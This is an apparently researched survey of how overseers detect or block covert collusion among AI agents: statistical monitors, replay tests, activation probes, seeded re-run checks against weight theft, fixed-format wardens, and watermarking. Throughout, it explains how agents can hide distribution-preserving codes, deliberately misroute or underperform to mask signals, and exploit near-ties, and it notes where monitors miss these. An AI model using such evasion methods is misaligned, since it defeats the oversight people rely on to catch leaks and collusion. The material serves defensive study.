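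Operators can remove the noise if they accept slower service. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations so that the batch no longer affects them, and according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for that version and an average of 34.35% for LMSYS's own. Another project, LLM-42, checks and redoes tokens only for requests that need a reproducible answer, so its overhead depends on how many requests need one.

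## What monitoring can and cannot detect

Monitoring looks for evidence that some of the agents' messages carry a code, without changing the messages as paraphrasing and low temperature do. The simplest monitors use only the messages, so they can detect a code only if coded messages differ statistically from ordinary ones.

### How many messages a monitor needs

Suppose innocent messages follow a distribution P, coded messages follow a distribution Q, and the monitor knows both. The best possible test compares the ratio Q(x)/P(x) with a threshold, as Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. For a series of independent messages, the ratios multiply, so the monitor can add their logarithms.

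Let D be the divergence between P and Q for one message, which is Cachin's measure, in natural units. If P and Q are close, an innocent message changes the total by −D on average and a coded message by +D. The variance is about 2D in both cases. After n messages, the average totals for innocent and coded traffic are 2nD apart, and the standard deviation is √(2nD). The number of standard deviations between them is therefore

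2nD / √(2nD) = √(2nD)

To catch half of the coded conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor needs a separation of 2.33 standard deviations, which takes about 2.7/D messages. The table gives the results of this approximation, with the divergence converted to bits.

| Divergence per message | Half caught, 1% false positives | Half caught, 0.1% false positives | 90% caught, 1% false positives |
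|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 39 messages | 69 | 94 |
| 0.01 bits | 390 | 690 | 940 |
| 0.001 bits | 3,900 | 6,900 | 9,400 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A real monitor needs more messages than this, because it rarely knows how a code changes the distribution. If the code preserves the distribution exactly, the separation is zero for any n, so even a monitor that knows the code does no better than chance.

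For one class of senders, Pandey and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on how far the best monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate. Their bounds imply that, at a divergence of about 0.01 bits per message, the monitor needs between about 50 and 600 messages to reach a difference of 50 percentage points. Denamganaï gives an upper limit of ½ + √(D/2) for the AUC, the chance that a coded message scores higher than an innocent one, where D is the divergence in nats. For a single message with a divergence of 0.01 bits, the limit is 0.56.

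If messages depend on each other, the monitor has to consider the whole series. Suppose an agent sends two messages, each containing a choice between two equally likely options, and the second choice always repeats the first. Each message looks ordinary on its own. A monitor that compares many such pairs will find that the choices always match, while in innocent messages they would match about half the time.

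### Why exact statistics do not reveal the leak

In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues examined how much an auditor could establish with unlimited data. Their auditor knows the exact distribution of the messages, the distribution of the private facts, how an honest sender would behave and which attacks to suspect. The auditor lacks only the knowledge of which private facts lay behind each message.

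Any coupling of facts and messages that fits the two distributions could then be the true one, so the leakage, measured as the mutual information between facts and messages, can be anything from zero to the most that such a coupling allows. In the supplier example, the company would see each wording of the confirmation half the time whether the agent picked it at random or according to the confidential file. The leak could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, and seeing more confirmations would not narrow the range.

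The range shrinks to a single value only if the message never varies or the private fact is already certain. Watching the receiver as well doesn't help if the receiver's actions depend only on the message and the auditor already knows how the receiver responds.

Even a monitor that knows the correct answer to the agent's task may miss extra information in the agent's messages. Pandey and colleagues construct two senders that each direct 16 kinds of incident to the right place, with the same joint distribution of correct routes, messages and receiver actions. One sender's messages reveal 4 bits, all about the route, while the other's reveal 5, including a private bit that the task did not require.

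The auditor can tell these two senders apart by comparing each message with the true private bit. One message-bit pair identifies the sender correctly 75% of the time. With n independent pairs, the rate rises to 1 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, because an honest sender's messages match all n private bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Seven pairs are therefore enough to keep the false-positive rate below 1%.

This assumes that the auditor knows which fact to check. The supplier's agent could have leaked the answer to any of the 1,000 questions in the purchasing file, and either wording could stand for "yes". To test all 2,000 possibilities with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the company would need 18 confirmations, each written from a file with fresh answers. The company could keep the necessary records because it owns the file, but it might lose €50,000 on the first order. If the agent and the supplier also share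 a secret key, the company may not be able to tell what the supplier learns, even from complete records.

### Detection rates in the routing experiment

Pandey and colleagues also tested monitors on messages from a language model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct read synthetic incident records and wrote short messages telling a receiver where to send each incident. Each record also contained a private bit that the receiver did not need.

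One covert sender changed the distribution of messages slightly and revealed the private bit in all 8,192 test rounds. A second preserved the distribution almost exactly and revealed the bit in 97.7% of rounds. Their routing accuracies were 98.6% and 98.95%, close to the honest sender's 98.9%. The table gives each monitor's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Monitor's information | Messages per decision | Sender that changed the distribution | Sender that preserved it |
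|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the message | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Characters in the text | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How improbable the model found the text | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| The first sender's rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The first sender's rule | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The code and the true private bit | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three generic monitors were useless against both senders. The monitor that knew the first sender's rule did almost as well on single messages as any monitor could, since the difference between the distributions limited the AUC to about 0.671. Pooling 16 messages improved its detection greatly. At the threshold the researchers had set in advance, it caught 36 of 64 coded collections and wrongly flagged one of 64 honest ones.

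Knowing the first sender's rule hardly helped to detect the sender that preserved the distribution. The monitor with the true private bit identified both senders perfectly, as the theory of pairing predicts. Giving the monitor the correct route made no difference, because nearly every message already included it.

The honest model's leaks helped the monitor catch the first sender. The honest model mentioned at least one administrative detail in 18.8% of its messages, although the prompt prohibited this. Pandey and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, this kind of sender is harder to detect when the honest model leaks less.

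### Testing the recipient's reaction

A hidden instruction has no effect unless the recipient reacts to it, so an overseer can look for the reaction. Denamganaï's test measures whether the intended recipient responds to the exact wording of a message more than an uninvolved agent does. The test requires logged prompts and a way to rerun them, but not access to the model's weights or knowledge of the code.

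1. Take a logged prompt in which the partner received a message from the suspected sender.
2. Have another model reword the message while keeping its meaning.
3. Run the partner's prompt several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one.
4. Do the same for an outsider. This is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
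5. Sort the replies into a few possible actions. For a seller these are to lower the price, hold it, raise it or withdraw the offer.
6. For each agent, measure the total variation distance between its actions under the two wordings, and subtract the distance between two sets of replies to the same wording.
7. Subtract the outsider's result from the partner's, and average over many messages.

Suppose the partner holds its price in all five replies to the original message but lowers it in four of five replies to the reworded one. The distance between the two sets of replies is 0.8. If two sets of replies to the same wording typically differ by 0.2 through chance alone, subtracting that leaves the partner with a score of 0.6. An outsider whose replies vary only by chance scores about zero after the same correction, so the gap between partner and outsider is about 0.6.

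#### Five kinds of market

Denamganaï ran the test in the DeepSeek markets described earlier, each with three sellers and three buyers. A script wrote the suspected seller's messages, so they had the same distribution with and without the code. The table gives the average gap over 40 messages from 10 markets. It also shows how many of the 10 markets were flagged as collusive by a message monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, when it read only the suspected seller's messages and when it read all sellers' messages.

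| Market | Gap (95% interval) | Flagged from one seller's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 | 9 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 | 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 | 10 |
| Private code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 | 6 |
| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 | 9 in both code-and-intention cases together |
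| Code and stated intention that disagree | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 | See the row above |

The last two rows come from different hours of the same ten markets. The gap was large whenever the pair had a code and near zero otherwise.

The message monitor missed every colluding pair when it read only one seller's messages. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion and only six of the ten with a code. The unscripted sellers had talked openly about minimum prices. An overseer might reasonably want to know about such talk, but the monitor never identified the colluding pair.

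#### Codes the test misses

The test detects only codes in the wording, because a paraphrase preserves any signal in the meaning. It also can't detect collusion that needs no private code, as in the markets where the two sellers shared a reward.

Other failures depend on the agents and the setting:

- **A shared convention.** The outsider runs on the partner's model. If the model learned the code in training, the outsider may react to it too, and the gap shrinks.
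- **An earlier message.** The test rewords only the latest message, so it can miss a signal in an earlier one.
- **Agents that expect the test.** Denamganaï assumes that the colluding agents don't know about the test and don't adapt to it.
- **A recipient outside the overseer's control.** The company in the supplier example cannot log or replay the prompts of an agent that the supplier runs.

The evidence comes from one model in one kind of market, with a simple code that the experimenter supplied. It doesn't show that the test would find a code that agents had developed themselves.

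### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a related measure that can also cover codes in the meaning. They compare a *Receiver*, which knows the code, with a *Sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. The overseer gives both a task with known answers and records how much the message improves each one's performance. The *steganographic gap* is

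(Receiver's score with the message − without it) − (Sentinel's score with the message − without it)

In the supplier example, a Receiver that knows the code correctly guesses whether there is a rival offer 50% of the time without the confirmation and 100% of the time with it. A Sentinel stays at 50%, so the gap is 50 percentage points. The hidden message has only 1 bit, but the gap is large because that bit determines the answer. Many hidden bits that were irrelevant to the task would produce no gap.

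Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that tracked a series of coin flips and wrote out their reasoning. They trained one model to use four code words for heads and tails. Its reasoning improved its own accuracy by 52 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for a model without the code words and 37 points for a model that had two of the four. Giving an untrained Sentinel more time to reason also narrowed the gap, because it deciphered the code more often.

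The result depends on the task the overseer chooses. In one test, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the digits readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the original question, but large when the task was to find remarks about being under evaluation. So an overseer who tests only for leaked prices could miss a leaked customer list.

A weak Sentinel can also produce a gap when there is no hidden code, because it is less capable in the subject. Comparing several Sentinels helps to rule this out. A Receiver could hide the gap by performing badly on purpose. Neither this measure nor the partner-outsider test can detect an effect that appears only after the test ends.

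A steganographic gap shows that a message contains information that an agent with the code can use, even if no agent has acted on it. The partner-outsider test shows that the partner's own decisions depend on the wording, and it doesn't require the overseer to guess what the secret is about. Anwar and colleagues' experiments mostly used a single model as both sender and receiver, with codes the researchers had created, so the steganographic gap is still unproven as a measure for agents that communicate with each other.

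### Probes on model activations

An overseer who runs the models can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether an agent is colluding. The bounds on message-only monitors do not apply to probes, because two identical messages can come from different internal states.

Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which players secretly signalled the card count. The best way of combining the agents' scores reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open-weight models. Claude models that read only the transcripts could not tell colluding games from non-colluding ones without examples. With examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games. The probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion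 had emerged without instructions.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a simpler explanation for much of this success. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by recognising the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not separate colluders from refusers (AUC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the context.

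The timing of a test can also inflate its results. A rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option reached an AUC of 0.990 after a committee had voted, but it could not be used before the vote. Text monitors also had little evidence before the vote, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had yet argued publicly for that option. At a 1% false-positive rate, two language models that read the discussion caught 10% and 25% of attempts.

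To isolate the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let them choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices still had an AUC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instructions. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best version of this probe caught 45% of attempts, compared with 86% for the probe that relied mostly on instructions.

A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful when an overseer cannot see them, for example after an attacker has slipped some into an agent's input. It may also detect goals that were not given as instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, the instruction-based probe separated the affected agents from honest ones with an AUC of 0.995. But at its usual threshold, it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest discussions.

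### What to log, how many messages to pool and which false-alarm rate to accept

What an overseer logs determines which tests it can run later. With messages alone, it can run only statistical tests. If it also stores the private input behind each message, it can check whether the wording depends on a secret. Storing complete prompts and the recipient's actions makes replay possible, and storing activations allows probes. These records are sensitive because a log that pairs each message with its private input exposes that input to the monitor.

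An overseer of agents from several companies usually cannot access the agents' prompts, private inputs or activations. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a monitor for this case, which checks whether messages, tool calls and timing, taken together, are related to outcomes over repeated runs. Ghanem has not yet measured how well it works.

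Pooling more messages strengthens a statistical test but delays the alarm. Testing repeatedly adds false alarms. An overseer who tests 100 independent batches of innocent messages at a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a *sequential test* that avoids this problem. The overseer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by Q(x)/P(x) after every message. For a 1% false-positive rate, the alarm goes off when the score reaches 100. Innocent traffic has at most a 1% chance of reaching that score, however long the overseer watches.

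Coded traffic reaches a score of 100 after about 6.6 bits of evidence (log₂ 100), which takes about 660 messages on average at 0.01 bits per message. Pooling evidence across messages can therefore expose agents that use a code for months, but it cannot stop a single message from revealing a damaging fact.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how rare collusion is and what an alarm leads to. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations are collusive and the overseer uses Mohsin and Rahman's probe for decisions. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detects 45% of attempts, which gives four or five correct alarms and about 100 false ones. At 0.1%, it detects 24%, which gives two or three correct alarms and 10 false ones. The stricter setting saves investigators a lot of work, but only the looser one reaches the 40% detection rate that was enough to make collusion unprofitable in the earlier trading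 example.

A monitor's actual false-positive rate often differs from the rate the overseer set. One of Pandey and colleagues' generic monitors had a target of 5% but wrongly flagged 14% of honest messages. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from one task to another, its false-positive rate rose from 1% to between 2.5% and 4%. Recalibrating on honest conversations from the new task corrects this without any examples of collusion, but it requires many honest conversations. With 1,000 of them, a 0.1% rate corresponds to a single false alarm, which is too few to set a threshold reliably.

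An alarm can also trigger a second test instead of an accusation. Denamganaï's full procedure takes 46 replies per message, including checks on whether the agents listen, so it is impractical for all traffic but practical for a few suspicious conversations. A message monitor would not flag conversations that use a distribution-preserving code, so the overseer would also have to run the recipient test on a random sample.

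## What re-running the model and fixing the message format can enforce

An overseer can stop a code without detecting it by removing the choices the code needs, so this works even against codes that leave no statistical trace. Re-running the model with the same random numbers leaves a server almost no freedom in picking tokens, and fixing the message format leaves an agent almost none in wording a decision.

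### Why a recorded seed makes sampling reproducible

Sampling software computes its random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The same model, input and seed should therefore always produce the same text.

Many servers use Gumbel-max sampling. For each candidate token, the software generates a random number g from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature T and adds it to the model's score z. It writes the token with the highest total, z + T·g. Suppose "big" and "large" have the same score and T is 1. If the seed gives 0.9 for "big" and 0.2 for "large", the software writes "big" every time it runs with that seed.

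This choice has 1 bit of entropy for someone without the seed, but none for a verifier who has the seed and the whole input. For that verifier, the entropy of text A falls from 100 bits to zero. The verifier expects one particular text, so they can detect even a covert scheme with zero divergence. A random 100-bit message in text A would differ from the expected text at 50 of the 100 choices on average.

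### How a trusted server checks each token

Rinberg and colleagues designed their check for a thief who has taken over a server that runs the model and who hides the model's weights in its answers to users. The check has five steps:

1. A trusted system logs every input, output and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It feeds each input and its answer to a clean copy of the model, which computes the scores for every position in a single pass.
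4. It adds the random numbers from the seed and compares the winning token at each position with the token that the user received.
5. A security team investigates differences that are too large to be innocent.

The trusted server reads the finished answer instead of writing its own, because a single early difference between the two would change the context for every later token. Reading is also three to five times faster than writing, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The server can check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers contain stolen data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

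#### The freedom that numerical noise leaves

The two runs do not match perfectly because rounding differs between them, as it does at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched, and that where they did not, typically only two or three tokens were possible. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and found that about 95% of positions had only one continuation. For a Llama model on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%.

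Rounding can change the winner only when two totals nearly tie, so the simplest score for a token is the gap between its total and the winning total. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but almost certainly not a gap of 3. Rinberg and colleagues use the gap to estimate how likely noise alone would have been to make the token win.

A dishonest server can still use the near-ties. If the verifier accepts any token whose total is within 0.1 of the winner's, the server can pick either of two equally likely tokens about 5% of the time at T = 1. On average, text A would then have 5 open choices instead of 100, and text B would have 0.4 instead of 8.

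### How far the check slows a theft

Rinberg and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a smaller Qwen model on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. Rather than simulating particular attacks, they counted how many tokens the verifier would accept at each position and assumed that a thief could use all of them.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this worst case came to less than 0.5% of the information an unchecked server could send. That would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200, so sending out a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about a day.

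The paper states two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives "< 10⁻²", or below 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The results are plotted as curves, with no table of numbers to show which is correct. The rate applies to each token, so an honest 400-token answer would contain four false flags on average at 1%, whereas only about one such answer in 25 would contain any at 0.01%.

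The factor of 200 also depends on the baseline, which is a server that can send any token, or about 16 bits per token. Half a percent of that is 0.08 bits. The covert schemes that Pang and Bai tested hide only 0.67 to 1.60 bits per token because they keep the text looking ordinary, so the 0.08-bit limit is about 8 to 20 times lower than what they achieve. At that limit, a 400-token answer could still carry up to 32 bits, far more than the one bit needed to reveal a damaging yes-or-no fact.

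A small leak per token can also add up quickly across a large data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still leak after this kind of check. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips at full use could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days.

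#### Turning token scores into alarms

A security team needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, which Rinberg and colleagues left open. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest one, an alarm at the first token that the check classes as dangerous. Over 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm for at least 98% of honest servers. Those answers contained between 50,000 and 110,000 tokens, so even one false flag per 10,000 tokens would produce at least five.

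Their own method is a sequential test with a 1% false-alarm limit. It records whether each answer contains mismatches at positions where the totals were not close, and compares how often this happens with the rate for honest answers. The test caught dishonest servers that did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

A server that knows the seed is harder to catch because it can make only changes that noise might have caused. For each model, the table gives the rate of mismatches caused by noise alone and the share of servers knowing the seed that the test caught within 250 answers at the highest leak rate tested.

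| Model | Tokens with innocent mismatches | Answers with at least one | Leak in bits per token | Servers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The test failed on the two models with the most innocent mismatches. At 0.030 bits per token, 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for sixteen 128-bit encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the check may slow the theft of a whole model enough to matter, but does not protect small secrets.

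Reducing the noise would leave less room to hide a signal. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a verifier can require an exact match if both servers use the same hardware and software and run slower calculations whose results do not depend on how the server groups requests. Mixed equipment adds noise, so when the honest servers used different chips, the average score for Qwen3-30B-A3B could no longer be used to reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

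### Leaks that a re-run cannot catch

The guarantee holds only if a thief cannot control the logs, the trusted server, the choice of answers to check or the seed. A server that could choose its own seeds could use them to influence the text, and the text would still pass the check.

Even with these measures, the check shows only that the server ran the model correctly. It detects a tampered server but, as Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge, not a model designed to leak information. If the supplier's agent writes "now confirmed", a trusted server with the same model file, prompt and seed writes the same words, so the check passes.

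Re-running the model, like lowering the temperature, prevents signals from being hidden in the sampling entropy, but the text still reveals information about the unseen input.

### Replacing free wording with a fixed format

A fixed format can stop the supplier's agent because it removes the choice of wording, whether the server or the model would have made it. Network engineers have long used the same idea in *active wardens*, devices that forward data packets but overwrite any field the sender could fill in freely. Cankaya and colleagues include one in their data-centre design.

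For agents, the warden can be a small program that extracts the decision from each message and sends the standard wording for that decision instead. All messages with the same decision are then identical. The program should follow simple fixed rules and have no access to the agent's private data, so it has nothing to leak.

Pandey and colleagues added such a program to their routing experiment with incident reports. Each message named one of four fault types and one of four severity levels, which together determine one of 16 routes, and ended with a short summary. The program kept the fault type and severity and discarded the summary. If it could not read a message, it sent "REJECT".

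The receiver had never used the summary, so its decisions stayed the same in all 57,344 comparisons. The decoder that had recovered the private bit in every test round was now right only 49.95% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

#### What a choice of 16 routes can reveal

With 16 possible messages, an agent can convey at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, whatever it originally wrote. This limit alone does not protect a secret, because if nobody checks which message the agent picks, it can use all 4 bits for private facts.

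Suppose instead that every incident has one correct route and the overseer checks whether the agent chose it. An agent that is always right has no freedom in choosing the route, so if the routes are equally common, each message reveals 4 bits about where the incident should go and nothing more about the private record.

Real agents make mistakes, and a dishonest agent can make them on purpose. Pandey and colleagues consider a private yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false for every correct route. They prove that if a fraction ε of routes are wrong, the messages reveal at most 2ε bits about this fact beyond what the correct route reveals.

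Someone who always receives the correct route learns nothing about the fact and guesses it right half the time. The recipient gets a different message only when the route is wrong, so errors limit the leak: the recipient's success rate can differ from 50% by at most ε. The limit of 2ε bits is exact in the extreme case where the agent picks a wrong route whenever the fact is true, because the agent is then wrong half the time and reveals the full bit.

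A more general bound covers everything in the private record. With K possible messages, they can reveal at most

h(ε) + ε·log₂(K − 1)

bits beyond the correct route, where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability ε. The first term covers whether the route is wrong, and the second covers which wrong route the agent chose. The table applies both bounds to the 16 routes.

| Conditions | One balanced yes-or-no fact | Whole private record |
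|---|---|---|
| Correct route plus one free two-way choice of wording | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Fixed format, routes unchecked | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| Fixed format, 1% of routes wrong | 0.02 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Fixed format, all routes correct | 0 | 0 |

In the experiment, the covert sender chose the wrong route in 115 of 8,192 rounds, or 1.40%. Its messages could therefore reveal at most 0.028 bits about the private bit, and no decoder could have guessed that bit correctly more than 51.4% of the time. Allowing for sampling error in the measured error rate raises the limit to 0.033 bits.

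#### Why a shared key does not help

When messages can be worded freely, a secret key can hide a code by changing what each wording means from one message to the next. A fixed format allows only one correct message for each incident, so there are no alternative wordings for a key to give meaning to.

The proof treats each possible key separately. For a known key, the agent is a sender with some error rate, and the limit of twice that rate applies. Averaging over all keys gives a limit of twice the overall error rate, as before. Pandey and colleagues write that a sender behind such a trusted program "can leak more only by misrouting more". An overseer who knows the correct routes can count those errors.

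The bound applies to a single message, but an agent may send many messages about the same secret. If each has an error rate of ε, then by the same argument n messages can leak at most 2nε bits in total. At an error rate of 1.40%, this limit reaches a full bit after 36 messages, so the bound no longer rules out fully revealing a yes-or-no fact. An overseer who corrected wrong routes before delivery would prevent this accumulation.

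#### What the format leaves open

The format controls only the content of a message, so an agent could still signal by replying early or late, or by not replying. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have their device also adjust the timing of packets.

The bound also does not protect information that the task requires. If nearly all incidents on one route come from the same customer, the correct route identifies that customer, and removing this leak would mean changing the task.

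The stronger guarantee requires a correct answer that someone can check. The company in the supplier example could allow one standard sentence for a confirmed order and compare the item, quantity and date with its own records. But if a report may recommend either Tuesday or Thursday, a fixed format still leaves one bit of choice. A rule such as "choose the earliest suitable day" would remove that choice. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a similar rule for near-ties between tokens, such as taking the first in alphabetical order.

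Many useful messages cannot be listed in advance, such as those agents write when they negotiate a contract, explain a diagnosis or review a program. Pandey and colleagues' bound does not cover recipients that need free text. The summary discarded in the routing experiment might have helped a human technician. Longer forms restore some flexibility, but they also restore some capacity for covert signals, since 20 fields with 16 options each can carry 80 bits if nobody can check the entries.

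A company can also split a message, so that the fields that trigger actions follow a fixed format and the explanation is paraphrased. Paraphrasing can still leave a few bits of hidden information.

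## Whether watermarking and preventing collusion conflict

Whether watermarking and preventing collusion conflict depends on the defence. A fixed format stops both a covert code in the wording and a watermark. Re-running the model leaves a watermark intact, and a paraphraser can replace the old watermark with a new one. The answer also depends on which of three claims is at issue: that a watermark uses up the entropy colluders need, that cutting entropy harms both signals, or that permitting watermarks means permitting covert channels.

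### How much room a watermark takes from a covert message

Watermarking is not a reliable defence against collusion, because it can leave enough of a text's free choices to hide a message. In text A, an ideal watermark with a 1% false-positive rate needs about 6.6 of the 100 bits, so an encoder that both marks the text and hides a message in it still has about 93 bits for the message. In text B, the same watermark takes 6.6 of the 8 bits, which leaves about 1.4 bits, enough for a yes-or-no answer.

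This calculation assumes the single encoder that He and colleagues model, which knows the message and the model's distribution and uses both to shape the whole text. But a provider and an agent usually act separately. The agent's model computes the token probabilities from its prompt and private inputs, and then the provider's software uses the key to draw from them. Because the agent acts first, the covert message reduces the entropy available for the watermark, and not the other way round.

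If an agent lets a private file determine 8 of text A's 100 choices, the key can influence only the other 92. Aaronson's detector then catches about 49% of the copies instead of 57%, while an ideal detector would still catch all of them. Hiding a single bit lowers Aaronson's rate only to 56%, which is too small a drop to reveal collusion.

The watermark blocks senders that need to control how tokens are drawn. In Aaronson's scheme, the key determines every draw, so a program would have to replace the sampler to hide data there. The watermark doesn't hinder the supplier's agent, because the confidential file determines the agent's wording. An agent that can request several drafts can also signal through which one it chooses, and the watermark stays intact in all of them. Rinberg and colleagues warn of a similar problem with servers that restart until they get a convenient draw, and want a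 limit on retries that auditors can check.

Two encoders can also work one after the other. *Lost in Overlap* (2024) examines text that carries one watermark and then receives a second. The second watermark shifts the distribution of words again, so the first one's detector may no longer find it. A covert code in the wording of an agent's message would probably become harder to read in the same way if a provider's model rewrote the message.

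### Which signal fails first when entropy falls

Cutting entropy harms both signals, but at different rates. The table shows the effect of reducing the number of fair two-way choices in a 400-token text like A, with both detectors at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Fair choices in 400 tokens | Aaronson's detector catches | Best possible detector catches | Longest covert message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 100% | 100 bits |
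| 50 | 14% | 100% | 50 bits |
| 25 | 5% | 100% | 25 bits |
| 8 | 2% | 100% | 8 bits |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 bit |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 bits |

Halving the number of choices makes the practical watermark unusable but only halves the length of the covert message. With one choice left, even the best watermark is useless, but the text can still carry a yes-or-no answer. Cutting entropy does slow the theft of long secrets, but an overseer who relies on it to block a yes-or-no answer has to cut entropy to zero, and will lose the watermark long before that.

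Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, show how quickly a real watermark weakens. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote Wikipedia passages while marking its output with Aaronson's scheme. For English outputs of 400 to 600 tokens, an unmarked text would score as high as the median marked one with the following probability:

- about 1 in 140 million at temperature 1.2;
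- 1 in 6,500 at temperature 1.0;
- 1 in 68 at temperature 0.8.

At 0.8, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore miss more than half of the marked texts. The paraphrases were about equally close in meaning to the originals at all three settings.

Rinberg and colleagues estimate that watermarks requiring only a small shared key carry at most about one bit per 128 bits of empirical entropy, while steganography can use nearly all of that entropy. Watermarks carry less because a detector has to distinguish watermarked text from all other text, usually without the prompt.

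A provider that wants a stronger watermark has a reason to keep entropy high, which conflicts with preventing collusion. In Fernandez and colleagues' tests, only the smaller, less predictable models produced strong watermarks. The larger models preserved meaning better but left less room for the watermark. If an overseer allows more variation in agents' messages to strengthen the watermark, the agents also get more room for covert signals.

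### One technique with two uses

The claim that watermarks enable covert channels has the most direct evidence. In *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, Zamir (2024) had Llama 2 write an email asking a professor to set an easier exam. The student meant to send it anonymously, but its wording encoded their initials, "OZ", in 10 bits. The scheme does not change the distribution of the model's replies, and no efficient test can find the message without the key.

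The method builds on the undetectable watermark that Zamir developed with Christ and Gunn. In principle, any watermark can carry a message if the provider has a separate key for each possible message and the detector tries them all. A ten-bit message would require 1,024 keys, and both the detector's work and its false positives would grow by the same factor. Zamir avoids this increase by encoding the message in small parts.

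The recipient needs only the text and the key, but doing without the prompt reduces the scheme's capacity. At the entropy that Roger and Greenblatt measured for Llama 2's answers, the displayed part of the email would have about 570 bits of entropy, of which the initials used less than 2%. The scheme also tolerates little editing.

Zamir names two uses for hiding a message in a model's output. A provider could record who used the model and when, or a model running offline could leak internal information to someone who later reads its replies. The initials in the email fit both descriptions, because the provider sees them as provenance data and the student sees them as a leak.

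*PIVOT* (2026) describes a later scheme for such payloads. The key determines each token's secret rank at each position, and the message affects which token is drawn without changing the output distribution. The detector reconstructs the ranks and tests all the candidate messages together.

#### Who controls the draw and who holds the key

Allowing providers to watermark text does not necessarily give agents a covert channel. To hide a message in the sampling, the sender must control the sampling and the recipient must have the key. An agent that reaches its model through a commercial interface normally has neither. The provider has both, and a thief who takes over the server could get them. Anyone who runs an open model controls its sampling, and banning watermarks would not stop them from hiding messages, because the methods are public.

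Rinberg and colleagues likewise point out that attackers who can choose the sampler's random numbers can use it as a covert channel, even though every token looks as probable as usual. Their check therefore requires a source of randomness that attackers cannot influence. A provider needs the same protection for its watermark, since someone who controls the random numbers can also omit the watermark.

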